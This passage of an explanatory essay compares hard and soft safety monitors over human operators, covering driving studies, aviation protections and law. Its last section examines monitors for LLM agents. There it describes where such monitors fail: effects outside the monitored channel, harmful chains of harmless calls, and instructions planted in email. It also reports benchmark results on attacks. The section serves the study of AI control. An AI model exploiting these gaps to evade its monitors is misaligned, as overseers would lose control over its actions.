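- 29 drove with a smooth filter, which changes the driver's input as little as it can and starts earlier.
- 25 drove with no filter.

Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition, and another five without help. The team told all the volunteers only that they might receive assistance in the middle session, so that any difference between the groups was less likely to come from believing they had an AI assistant. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of each correction.

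Both filters used the same safety function, Q(x, u). It estimates the smallest margin the car will have to the edge of the track or the other car if the driver gives command u now and the fallback controller drives from then on. V(x) is the value of Q for the best available command. The smooth filter looks for the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7·V(x)

One step may therefore use up at most 30 per cent of the remaining margin. The filter runs 30 times a second, so the margin could shrink to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, of its original size within a third of a second. Even this fairly strict setting lets the driver get close to the edge quickly, but the corrections begin before the car reaches it.

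Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no accidents. They left the track significantly less often and had significantly fewer accidents overall than unassisted drivers. They also did slightly better than drivers with the last-moment filter, but not by a statistically significant margin. The groups did not differ significantly in collisions with the other car.

The two filters differed more clearly in how they treated the driver's input. The smooth filter intervened for 30.3 per cent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 per cent for the last-moment filter. However, it changed the input less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305 on a scale that combines steering, throttle and brake. Drivers using the smooth filter also reported a significantly stronger sense of control. They seem to have minded small corrections less than large ones, even though the small ones were more frequent.

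The unassisted group reported the strongest sense of control, but its lead over the smooth-filter group was not statistically significant. The team concludes from this that the smooth filter does not compromise agency. That conclusion is too strong, because a small loss of control could easily go undetected in groups of 25 to 29 people. The evidence on misreading is weaker still. Drivers rated the last-moment filter as less predictable than unassisted driving, but their answers to the two questions meant to measure predictability hardly agreed. The consistency score was 0.175, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

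The study does not show that a proved filter works with people, because the filters it tested used a learned safety function. The team proves that the exact safety function, Q, would keep the car in the safe set and always leave at least one permitted command. The filters instead used a neural network that approximates Q after more than three weeks of training, and whose accuracy the team did not prove. Because of the network's errors, the results were unsatisfactory when the filter searched all possible commands for the nearest one that the network rated as safe, so the team limited the search to mixtures of the driver's command and the fallback's.

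Even an exact function would not have ruled out collisions, because the team trained the filter against ordinary opponents rather than ones trying to cause a crash. Guarding against an opponent who might swerve at any moment would make overtaking impossible. The near-absence of accidents is therefore good test evidence for this car, this track and this kind of opponent.

### Stiffening the steering wheel or disconnecting it

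Drivers in the racing study could not overpower the filter, but designers of systems for public roads often let drivers do so. In 2014, Itoh and Inagaki compared three ways of stopping a driver from changing lanes into a car in the blind spot: a warning sound, a soft protection that stiffened the steering wheel, and a hard protection that cancelled the driver's input and set the tyre angle itself. The hard protection prevented collisions more effectively than the other two, which performed about equally. Drivers accepted it as readily as the soft protection.

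Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, then followed 42 drivers for a month to see how they adapted to such a system. Once a week, the drivers overtook slower cars in a motorway simulator, sometimes when another car was dangerously close in the next lane. The system disconnected the steering wheel if that car was in the blind spot, and only stiffened the wheel for three other hazards. Each driver faced each hazard once a week. The drivers read a two-page manual before the second week's tests, had half an hour of training with slides before the third, and had half an hour of practical training before the fourth. Muslim and Itoh counted a crash whenever the two cars came within one second of colliding.

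| Week | Crashes in the blind-spot test (hard protection from week 2) | Crashes in the other three tests (soft protection from week 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no protection | 35 of 42 | 42 of 126 | 77 of 168 |
| 2, manual only | 9 of 42 | 17 of 126 | 26 of 168 |
| 3, training with slides | 1 of 42 | 7 of 126 | 8 of 168 |
| 4, practical training | 0 of 42 | 0 of 126 | 0 of 168 |

The nine crashes in the second week happened even though the drivers could not steer into the other car. Muslim and Itoh suggest that this was because the drivers still controlled their speed. If so, the hard protection limited the steering but not the car as a whole, and a proof about steering commands alone would not have ruled out these crashes. Muslim and Itoh attribute the crashes under soft protection to the drivers' ability to override it. The hazards were different, so the table does not show which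 protection works better.

The drivers also seem to have fought the system at first. Their average maximum steering angle in dangerous situations rose from about 6 degrees in the first week to 10 in the second, then fell to 3 in the third and 2 in the fourth. Muslim and Itoh attribute this to the drivers not yet having an accurate idea of what the system would do. From the second week to the fourth, crashes fell from 26 to zero while the system stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the drivers. Training may have caused it, but so may practice, because every driver went through the same stages and no group continued without training. The drivers could not see or feel the crashes, so they had less to fear than on a real road.

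A person may also have a good reason to fight the monitor. In *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる* (2018), a Japanese text on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, Inagaki considers hard protection effective if someone can guarantee that the machine's judgement is never wrong. He then imagines a tanker full of petrol braking so suddenly that the driver behind cannot stop in time. A monitor that checks only the next lane would keep the driver in the lane behind the tanker. The theorem about the next lane would still be true, but the specification would have left out the greater danger. Drivers can see things missing from the monitor's state variables, whereas a learned controller often relies on the same sensors as its monitor.

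### Operators that engineers can rerun

A learned controller can also come to rely on a monitor, as did the learners that were credited with their shield's corrections. Unlike with a human operator, engineers can freeze the controller so that it stops learning, and run it through the same situation thousands of times with the monitor on and off. If they find a bad habit, they can retrain the controller with the monitor in place and repeat the tests.

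The racing team did something similar when it tested settings for the smooth filter. A trained driving program raced for ten minutes with each of ten settings. The driver was the same in every run, so any consistent difference came from the filter. Settings that let the margin shrink only slowly gave a smoother ride but changed the driver's input more. A setting of 0.7 gave the best balance, and the researchers had also preferred it when they tried the filter themselves.

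A person would have improved, tired or remembered the earlier settings over those ten runs. With human drivers, the team tested only one setting and needed a separate group for each condition. Muslim and Itoh had the same difficulty, because each driver came back in the second week with the experience of the first. If the drivers had been programs, the researchers could have restored copies saved in the first week and trained one set while the other only practised. This would have separated the two explanations for the fall in crashes.

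The main advantage of a frozen controller is that it is easier to test. Engineers can establish how a particular version behaves with a monitor, and then install that same version. They cannot do this with a driver, whose behaviour may change again after a year with the same car. A frozen controller can still do something unexpected in a situation that nobody has tried, and there the proof for all commands is as useful as it is for a person.

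### How much extra risk cancels the benefit

People may respond to protection by taking more risk, which psychologists call risk compensation. A simple calculation shows how much of it a monitor can absorb. Suppose the monitor prevents a share e of the accidents that would otherwise follow from dangerous situations, and the operator gets into such situations k times as often as before. The number of accidents then changes by the factor

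k·(1 − e)

If a monitor prevents a fraction e of accidents and operators get into danger k times as often with it, the benefit disappears when k reaches 1/(1 − e). In the second week of Muslim and Itoh's experiment, the system prevented about two-thirds of the crashes, so drivers would have cancelled its benefit by getting into danger about three times as often. With a monitor that prevents 98 per cent of accidents, the figure is fifty times.

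If the assumptions of a safety theorem always held, e would be 100 per cent for the accidents it covers, and risk-taking could not cause one. But 1 − e includes every case where an assumption fails. Risk-taking can also increase this share, so the calculation with a fixed e is optimistic. For example, a driver who trusts the monitor enough to go fast in heavy rain depends on it more often, and on roads where its braking figure is wrong.

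The studies give little idea of how large k is. In the racing experiment, both filter groups drove slower laps in the last session, when they no longer had their filters, while the unassisted group kept improving. The team sees this as a possible sign of over-reliance, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also concern skill rather than willingness to take risks. The interviews with F-16 pilots about Auto GCAS did not measure k either.

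### When the limits themselves drift

A proof can ignore the person only while its limits concern the machine. Some designers also want to limit the strain on the person, and for that they need a model of how people respond. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, study a pilot and an automatic assistant whose commands add up to move an aircraft's elevator. A filter decides how much of the assistant's command to allow. It overrules the assistant and never the pilot, but it uses the pilot's workload to set the limits. Uzun and Yildiz define workload as

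w = y² + (dy/dt)²

where y is the pilot's command. Large or rapidly changing commands therefore count as hard work.

A filter may keep allowing a fault if it derives the permitted workload from the flight in progress. A faulty assistant disturbs the flight, the pilot reacts, and the filter adjusts its limits to the disturbed flight. As a simplified example, suppose a filter lets the assistant raise the workload by up to 10 per cent from its latest value. A fault that adds 5 per cent at every update never breaks this rule, but after 20 updates the workload is 2.65 times what it was. If the limit were 10 per cent above the workload without assistance, the filter would intervene at the second update.

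Uzun and Yildiz prevent this drift by tying the limits to a simulated flight without assistance:

1. The filter runs a model of the pilot and the aircraft with the assistant switched off.
2. It calculates the permitted range of workload from this simulated flight.
3. It also limits how far the real flight may depart from the simulated one.
4. It changes the assistant's command as little as these limits require. Switching the assistant off always satisfies them, so the filter always has a solution.

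They prove that the workload then stays within its range, and they test the method in a simulated F-16 that has to follow a changing pitch angle. The table compares the tracking error with that of the pilot alone.

| Assistant | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Command drifts steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Command frozen | +7.5% | −0.5% |
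| Command reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Command amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter contained every fault but gave up more than half of the benefit of a healthy assistant. The larger weakness is the pilot model, a linear equation with a fixed gain and two fixed time constants. The pilot in the simulation obeyed this equation exactly, but a real pilot who is tired, or startled by the fault, may not. The simulated flight then no longer matches what that pilot would have done without assistance. This theorem therefore depends on an assumption about the human that a veto over all commands does not need.

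### When the human is the backup controller

A design that hands control to a person relies even more on assumptions about people. Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, published in 2014, consider a car that drives itself and occasionally asks its driver to take over. They regard it as unsafe for software to override a driver, because engineers can hardly model the whole environment. Their controller has to meet four conditions:

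- **Monitoring:** It decides whether it needs the driver from what has happened so far, without relying on predictions.
- **Minimal intervention:** It calls the driver as seldom as possible, weighing the chance of a failure against the cost of the driver's time.
- **Prescience:** It calls at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the driver's response time.
- **Conditional correctness:** It drives safely until the call and for the next T − 1 steps.

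To build such a controller, an algorithm first maps the ways in which other traffic could force a failure. It excludes all states too close to a failure for the driver to respond in time. It then looks at the moves by other cars that lead towards those states and selects the set with the lowest penalty to treat as warning signs. In one example, the car must keep another car in view while a third may cut in and block the view. With T set to one step, the controller calls the driver after any of three combinations of moves by the other two cars.

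Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm produces a controller that meets all four conditions, provided that no failure is possible within T steps of the start. But the backup here is a person, unlike the verified backup in a Simplex design. The proof assumes that the driver has taken over by the end of the time allowed, and it doesn't cover what the driver does afterwards.

Li and colleagues cite a response time of 1 to 2.5 seconds, from a 1982 publication on drivers' reactions to road events. Later research on automated cars suggests that no single number is adequate. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. On average, people took over faster in urgent situations, after a sound or vibration, and if they had already experienced a take-over in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a device or doing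 something that required looking away from the road. The times also varied more between people when the average was longer.

These averages don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individuals can take much longer than the average, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow drivers, and that half of all drivers take over within 2 seconds and five out of six within 3.3 seconds. About a third would then need more than 2.5 seconds, and T would have to be about 9.4 seconds to include all but one driver in a thousand. At 100 km/h, the car covers 69 metres in 2.5 seconds and 261 metres in 9.4.

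Designers cannot solve this simply by choosing a very large T. The controller would have to call the driver long before a possible failure, when the danger might still pass on its own, and in dense traffic a possible failure might always be less than 9.4 seconds away. An earlier call is also less urgent, and people respond more slowly when there is less urgency. Response time may therefore grow with the time allowed, although Martens and Zhang warn that comparisons between studies show correlation, not cause. They add that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel within T seconds without understanding the traffic satisfies the condition in Li and colleagues' theorem but may still crash.

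*Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche et al., 2016) instead includes the operator's imperfections in the calculation. Its example is a drone that watches a road network, partly on its own and partly under remote control. Including these imperfections is more realistic than assuming a perfect operator with a fixed response time, but the resulting guarantee is only as accurate as its description of the operator.

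## Who should have the last word, the operator or the monitor?

Under hard protection the monitor has the last word, while under soft protection a determined operator can override it. Auto GCAS takes control from fighter pilots and has saved several of their lives, but Li and colleagues thought it unsafe for software to override a driver. The safety theorems cannot settle which kind of protection is better, because they assume that the monitor has correct data and a complete specification. The choice depends on how often the operator and the monitor are each wrong, and how much harm their mistakes do.

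### Unconscious, mistaken and hostile operators

An unconscious operator, like the student pilot over Arizona, needs a monitor that acts by itself. Soft protection is enough in that case because the operator cannot override it. The case for hard protection is stronger when the operator is mistaken, because a mistaken operator may push through a stiff steering wheel or fight a correct recovery.

A hostile operator will use any available override. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) reconstructs the flight. The captain left the cockpit half an hour after take-off from Barcelona. Within 30 seconds, the co-pilot had changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest value it accepts. He kept the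 cockpit door locked and did not answer the radio. The aircraft descended for ten minutes with the autopilot engaged. A terrain warning sounded for the last 25 seconds, but the warning system could not control the aircraft.

The descent didn't trigger the A320's envelope protection, because it was steady and the speed stayed within the aircraft's operating limit. It would have triggered a monitor like Auto GCAS. By the formula given earlier for that system's pull-up, an airliner pulling 2.5 g could level off from such a shallow descent in about 35 feet, although here it would also have had to climb over rising ground. But the co-pilot could have switched the monitor off unless the switch was out of his reach, and even then he might have shut down the engines instead. A hard veto stops a hostile operator only if it covers every control that could cause a crash.

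The cockpit door was also a kind of hard protection. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required doors that resist forced entry, on the assumption that any threat would come from the cabin. The lock gave the last word to whoever was inside. The BEA wrote, "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." It considered other designs, such as a fingerprint reader that would let the crew back in, but recommended no change because it judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater threat. Designers of a hard veto also bet in advance on which party is more likely to be dangerous.

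Airlines normally rely on a second pilot to take over if the first one fails. The BEA notes that this works when a pilot faints, but that some pilots have crashed aircraft on purpose with a colleague beside them. It suggests that the accepted risk of missing a mental disorder that could lead to such an act should be at least a hundred times lower than the accepted risk of physical incapacity. It concedes that medical screening may not reduce the risk that far, which strengthens the case for an automatic safeguard.

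### What the operator may know

The main argument for soft protection is that operators sometimes have information the monitor lacks. Inagaki's driver could see the petrol tanker braking ahead, and Captain Sullenberger knew he was about to land on a river. An override can also let the crew regain control when a faulty sensor triggers the protection.

Another argument for giving operators the last word is that they bear the responsibility. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, quote the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Drivers can hardly meet that duty while a computer overrides their steering. It would also be unfair to blame someone for a crash they tried to avoid if the monitor stopped them.

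Inagaki and Sheridan reply that formal authority is of little use to someone who has no time to exercise it. If a driver has half a second to react, it may be unwise to hold them responsible just because the designers left the decision to them. This weakens the argument from responsibility in fast emergencies, but not where the operator has time to think.

### Airbus and Boeing

Boeing and Airbus, the two largest makers of airliners, chose different answers to this question. Boeing (2000) said it believed that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane". On its fly-by-wire 777, a pilot who approaches a limit gets warnings and feels the controls become heavier, but can still exceed the limit. An Airbus pilot cannot exceed 2.5 g, according to Aviation Today (1999), even though the structure has a 50 per cent safety margin and could probably withstand about 3.75 g.

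A rough calculation shows what this limit can cost. Suppose a pilot in level flight sees a ridge three seconds ahead and pulls up at n times gravity. Ignoring the time the force takes to build up, the aircraft gains a height of

½ · (n − 1) · G · t²

where G is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. At 2.5 g it gains 66 metres in three seconds, and at 3.75 g it gains 121. The extra 55 metres might save the aircraft, if it is flying fast enough for the wings to produce that much lift.

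But the Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back at once without fear of stalling or breaking the wings. A pilot with soft limits has to judge how hard to pull, and may stop short of even 2.5 g. Hard limits could therefore let an average pilot use more of the aircraft's capability, while preventing a very good pilot from using all of it. Boeing's statement cites history and human-factors research in support but gives no accident figures, and it comes from an air-show presentation that also advertised cheaper training. Boeing later departed from the principle with MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down while pilots pulled back.

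US regulators accept both approaches. The *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017) proposed common rules for them. It came from a working group of the FAA's rulemaking committee whose members included Airbus, Boeing and the European regulator EASA. The report used "protection" as the general term and "limiting" for functions that the pilot cannot override.

The FAA based its requirements for the Airbus A321neo XLR on that proposal. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) explain that such protections prevent a pilot from exceeding limits "inadvertently or intentionally", and that the pilot may or may not be able to override them. In either case, the protections must meet several conditions:

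- They must not interfere with the manoeuvres that pilots need in normal flight and emergencies.
- They must not conflict with each other when several act at once.
- If the aircraft ends up outside its limits anyway, they must not hinder its recovery.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, sent the only comment the FAA received, and it supported the conditions. The agency had already accepted a limit on intentional commands for the A350 in its *Special Conditions* (2014). For the Bell 525 helicopter, FAA (2018) describes protection against dangerous commands from "the pilot or an autopilot", so the same limits apply to both.

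### A probabilistic case for the machine

Inagaki and Sheridan argue that a machine sometimes has to take authority on its own initiative, even in a design centred on people. In one of their cases, a driver starts to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind. To help, the computer must detect the lane change, with probability a, and recognise the danger, with probability d. Hard protection then blocks the manoeuvre. Soft protection works only if the driver also gives up the attempt, with probability r. The chances of preventing a collision are:

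- hard protection: a·d
- soft protection: a·d·r

Since r cannot exceed 1, hard protection is always at least as good as soft protection at preventing the collision, even if the computer is often wrong. For example, with a = 0.95, d = 0.98 and r = 0.8, hard protection prevents 93 per cent of the collisions and soft protection 74 per cent. A warning has the same formula as soft protection, with r replaced by the probability that the driver heeds the warning, so automatic braking prevents more collisions than a warning to brake.

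The formulas assume that the computer's errors about the driver are independent of its errors about the traffic. If they aren't, for example because one electrical fault affects both sensors, the product a·d is wrong, but hard protection still performs better because soft protection needs the driver to give way. Inagaki and Sheridan also assume that the computer reliably carries out its decisions. This assumption matters more, since a jammed steering lock could itself cause accidents.

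The ranking covers only situations that really are dangerous. Let f be the probability that the computer mistakes a safe lane change for a dangerous one. All three designs respond wrongly to a safe lane change with probability a·f, but a driver can ignore a warning or push through soft protection. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that the consequences differ, but do not include this difference in the formulas.

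Adding them shows when the ranking would reverse. Suppose one lane change in 1,000 is dangerous and would end in a collision, f is 1 per cent, and drivers override soft protection whenever it is wrong. Let c be the probability that wrongly blocking a safe lane change causes an equally bad accident. Hard protection is better overall if

0.001 × 0.98 × 0.2 > 0.999 × 0.01 × c

The left side represents the collisions that only hard protection prevents, and the right side represents the accidents that only hard protection causes. The factor a appears on both sides and cancels. Hard protection leads to fewer accidents if c is below about 2 per cent, which is one accident for every 51 wrongly blocked lane changes. c may well be that low on an empty motorway, but not beside a braking tanker.

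Inagaki and Sheridan also point out that a computer can reduce its false activations by waiting for more information, but that a late warning leaves the driver too little time. A monitor that acts by itself can therefore wait longer, as Auto GCAS does.

People may still reject the design that prevents the most collisions. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and two colleagues published in 2007 and 2008, drivers accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though the computer made no errors. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people welcome a machine that does what they failed to do, but resent being stopped from doing what they want. Itoh and Inagaki's later comparison found no such reluctance.

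### Five emergencies and twenty false activations

False activations can outnumber rescues even when a monitor is accurate, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a fleet flies a million hours and meets five emergencies that would each end in a crash. The monitor detects 98 per cent of them, so it makes 4.9 rescues on average. It also intervenes 20 times when there is no danger. The share of justified interventions is

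4.9 / (4.9 + 20) ≈ 0.20

To a pilot, four out of five of the monitor's interventions are mistakes. The monitor is still well worth having if those mistakes do no harm, and they would cancel its benefit only if about one in four caused a crash.

If pilots can switch the monitor off, their annoyance matters too. If they do so for a share s of the flight hours, the expected number of rescues falls to

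4.9 · (1 − s)

A second monitor might detect only 90 per cent of emergencies but intervene wrongly only twice. It would make 4.5 rescues, and about 69 per cent of its interventions would be justified. If pilots always left it on, it would save more aircraft than the first monitor whenever s exceeded about 8 per cent. A less sensitive monitor can therefore be safer under soft protection.

The formula assumes that emergencies are equally likely in every hour. But pilots are most likely to switch off a ground-collision monitor when they fly low, because it interrupts them most often then. If low flying made up 10 per cent of the hours but 60 per cent of the emergencies, switching the monitor off for those hours would cut the rescues from 4.9 to about 2, rather than to the formula's 4.4.

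The size of s in practice is uncertain. For a 1998 MIT master's thesis, *Effect of false alarm rate on pilot use and trust of automation*, Cafarelli tested US Air Force pilots in a realistic F-16 simulator. They flew with a missile-warning sensor that had two levels of automation and three rates of false alarms. As false alarms increased, the pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred the lower level of automation. But even pilots with little trust in it preferred some automation to switching it off, which Cafarelli attributes to the difficulty and danger of the task.

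This suggests that s may stay small when pilots feel threatened. It is weaker evidence about a veto, because a false missile warning only distracts the pilot, while a false pull-up takes control of the aircraft. The danger from missiles was also obvious, whereas pilots who fly into the ground often don't know they are in danger, and some did switch off the early ground-warning systems.

Even while the sensor was on, false alarms made pilots react more slowly to alerts, and more missiles hit them. A design that relies on the operator to respond therefore loses some protection even if nobody turns the monitor off. A monitor that acts by itself avoids this particular loss.

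### Certifying a monitor instead of the operator

Certification determines whether a system meets a set of criteria or standards. Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a near-term route to certifying both autonomous controllers and safety-critical systems that people control. The standards organisation ASTM sets out such a route in F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an edition it still lists as active.

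F3269-21 calls the unverified source of commands the complex function. Developers do not have to build it to the usual aerospace standards. They must build four other components to the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands:

- an input manager, which checks the incoming data;
- a safety monitor;
- a switch, which selects the source of the commands;
- a recovery function, which corresponds to the backup controller.

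Crossing the system's predefined bounds counts as a failure of the whole runtime-assurance system, whatever the complex function did. The developer can update the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

ASTM wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft, but says that parts of it may apply to crewed ones. A human may act as either the complex function or the recovery function. The first role fits the theory well, because the proof needs no evidence about the source of commands. The second is awkward, because the standard defines a recovery function as "assured", which requires sufficient evidence of rigour. For a pilot, that evidence comes from training, tests and medical examinations. The Germanwings co-pilot had passed his last medical examination eight months before he deliberately crashed the aircraft.

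Manufacturers cannot certify an aircraft by following F3269-21 alone, because the aviation authority also has to accept the method. When ASTM approved this edition in July 2021, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. The FAA's special conditions for Airbus let a manufacturer limit a pilot's commands, but they do not establish that such limits are enough to certify an unverified neural network that flies the aircraft.

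### What European law requires on the road

European rules on speed assistance give the driver the last word. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, drivers must be able to override the system and switch it off, though it comes back on whenever they restart the car. The requirement has applied to new car models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024.

The same lawmakers require a hard limiter on lorries. They may treat cars and lorries differently because a lorry's limiter only has to measure the lorry's own speed, while a car's speed assistance also has to identify the local limit, which it can get wrong.

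### Does the AI Act forbid a hard veto?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in the water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

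Article 14 will rarely apply directly to the monitors in aircraft, cars and trains. The Act leaves these vehicles mainly to their own safety laws, although EU legislators must take Article 14 into account when they add rules on AI to those laws. The Act's definition of AI is also not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, such as a monitor that checks whether d ≥ v²/(2b). If such a monitor vetoes commands from a neural network, it helps people control the AI.

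A monitor that is itself a high-risk AI system can conflict with Article 14 when it overrules a person. Suppose a water company installs a learned monitor that blocks dangerous valve commands. If nobody could lift the block, this would be hard to reconcile with the right to override the system's output. But Article 14 gives that right to the people assigned to oversight, who need not include the operator at the valves. The company could let only a supervisor lift the block, which would make it a hard protection for the operator but not for the company as a whole.

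The duty to provide a stop function is easier to reconcile with a veto. Because the system has to stop in a safe state, the monitor could respond to the stop button with its backup manoeuvre. Article 14 has no exemption for a monitor with a safety proof, although a provider might argue that an override that could only cause harm is not "appropriate and proportionate".

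## Where does verification break down when the overruled party is an open-ended AI?

The safety theorems allow commands from any source, so in principle they cover an AI system as well as a pilot. Several teams have tried to build monitors for AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) to carry out tasks. Agents act by calling tools, such as a mail client, a code interpreter or a payment service. They are open-ended because nobody fixes their tasks and actions in advance. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture as a relevant model for such agents, but says that how to adapt such concepts to language-driven controllers is an open question.

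Suppose a small company gives an agent access to its mailbox, software and bank account, and asks engineers to build a Simplex monitor for the agent. The monitor needs a state, limits on that state, a model that predicts the effect of each command, a backup that is always safe, and a channel that every command must pass through. The engineers can supply all five for a payment limit.

### A payment limit that holds for any agent

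An agent's language model requests an action by writing a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) monitors these calls. All of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through them, and each call has a fixed structure, unlike the free text in which the model reasons.

A rule against payments above €500 only requires the monitor to read one number. But twenty payments of €499 would still move €9,980, so the company also wants a daily limit, L. Let s be the total paid so far today and a the amount of the proposed payment. The monitor allows the payment if

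s + a ≤ L

and otherwise refuses it. The proof is the same induction as for the car and the wall. The total starts below L, an allowed payment keeps it there, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The agent may misread an invoice or obey an instruction that a stranger planted in an email, and the total still never passes L.

The proof assumes that the agent has no other way to pay and that the bank carries out each payment only once. If the company runs several agents, their payments also have to count toward one total. For such cases, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a shared record of facts that no single agent's history contains.

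Suppose the company adds a second rule that the agent must not mislead a customer. The table compares what the engineers have available for each rule.

| Ingredient | Car and wall | Payment limit | Not misleading a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Total paid today | What the customer knows and believes |
| Limit | Distance above zero | s ≤ L | No agreed formula |
| Model | Equations of motion | Addition | How this person will read a message |
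| Backup | Full braking | Refuse the payment | Silence, which can also mislead |
| Channel | The car's controls | The payment tool | Every message, document and program the agent writes |

### What is missing for the second rule

Some of the missing state could be recorded but isn't. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of recorded agent runs. None included real timestamps, a structured description of the system's state, or a note of which actions were reversible. The largest, AgentDojo, contained no explicit approval in 6,899 runs, because its users give one instruction at the start and get no further turns. The researchers propose twelve fields that every record should contain, and consider them easy to add. Better records would let a monitor enforce rules such as "delete nothing without approval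 from the last 24 hours". But they still would not contain what a customer already believes, which a monitor would need to determine whether a message is misleading.

The limit is harder to supply than the state. For example, "Most customers choose the premium plan" may be true and still mislead someone who would be better off with the basic plan. The engineers could enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing only messages from an approved list. Like Schneider's ban on sending anything after reading a secret file, this rule would block many harmless messages. It would also remove much of the reason for using an open-ended agent.

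R-Judge, one of the three collections, gives an idea of how much rules about structure can detect. It contains 571 records that people labelled safe or unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues checked them against five general rules, which require prior approval for taking destructive actions, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out and changing device settings. The rules fired on 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the problem was the meaning of a text, such as misinformation or dangerous advice, which could not be detected from the sequence of actions.

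A Simplex monitor also has to predict where a command leads. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a shield needs to know the safety-relevant dynamics of its environment, and that this knowledge is not available for the environments of language-model agents. They add that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time. The water-tank shield can plan for the worst case because the inflow has a known limit. What a person may do after reading an email has no comparable limit, so a monitor that assumed the worst would have to block every email.

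Stopping is a safe backup when a monitor overrules a car's controller, but it can do harm when the monitor overrules an AI agent. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the company with two incomplete copies. If the agent has promised a customer an answer by Friday, stopping breaks that promise.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar et al., 2025) compared several responses to a forbidden action on a benchmark of attacks against agents, with an agent that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

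| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

The last response did best, but it has no backup controller of the kind Simplex uses. The monitor blocks the dangerous call, then relies on the same unverified model to find another way to finish the task.

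Some harm arises only from a combination of steps that are each harmless. The monitor can easily check the daily payment total by adding up the amounts, but in other cases the designers must know beforehand which combinations matter. Another collection, STAC, contains 483 chains of ordinary-looking calls that end in a harmful one. The five general rules fired on the harmful last step in 71.8 per cent of them. The remaining 136 chains ended in actions that the rules did not cover, such as editing a spam filter or a calendar.

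Finally, the agent can have effects outside the monitored channel. Progent does not check the text of an agent's answers, and one of its two installation modes cannot reach tools built into the agent. Programs that the agent writes are a larger gap. The monitor registers that the agent saved a file, but the effects come when somebody runs the program, perhaps weeks later and with wider permissions. No algorithm can decide in advance, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. The company can run the program in an environment that blocks deletion, which is again an exact rule, but no such environment can ensure that the program calculates the right price for each customer.

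### What rule enforcement achieves in tests

The monitors researchers have built for agents mostly enforce rules of the first kind, about tools, arguments and the order of calls. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the monitor checks before any transfer whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, prompts the user to confirm. Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, in tasks that averaged 10 to 25 seconds.

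Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on an agent that controls a household robot. With hand-written rules, the agent carried out none of the hazardous tasks, which spanned ten categories and included pouring water onto a laptop. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. When OpenAI's o1 language model wrote the rules instead, they had a recall of 70.96 per cent, so they missed almost three hazards in ten. One rule missed the hazard of putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. Another banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant.

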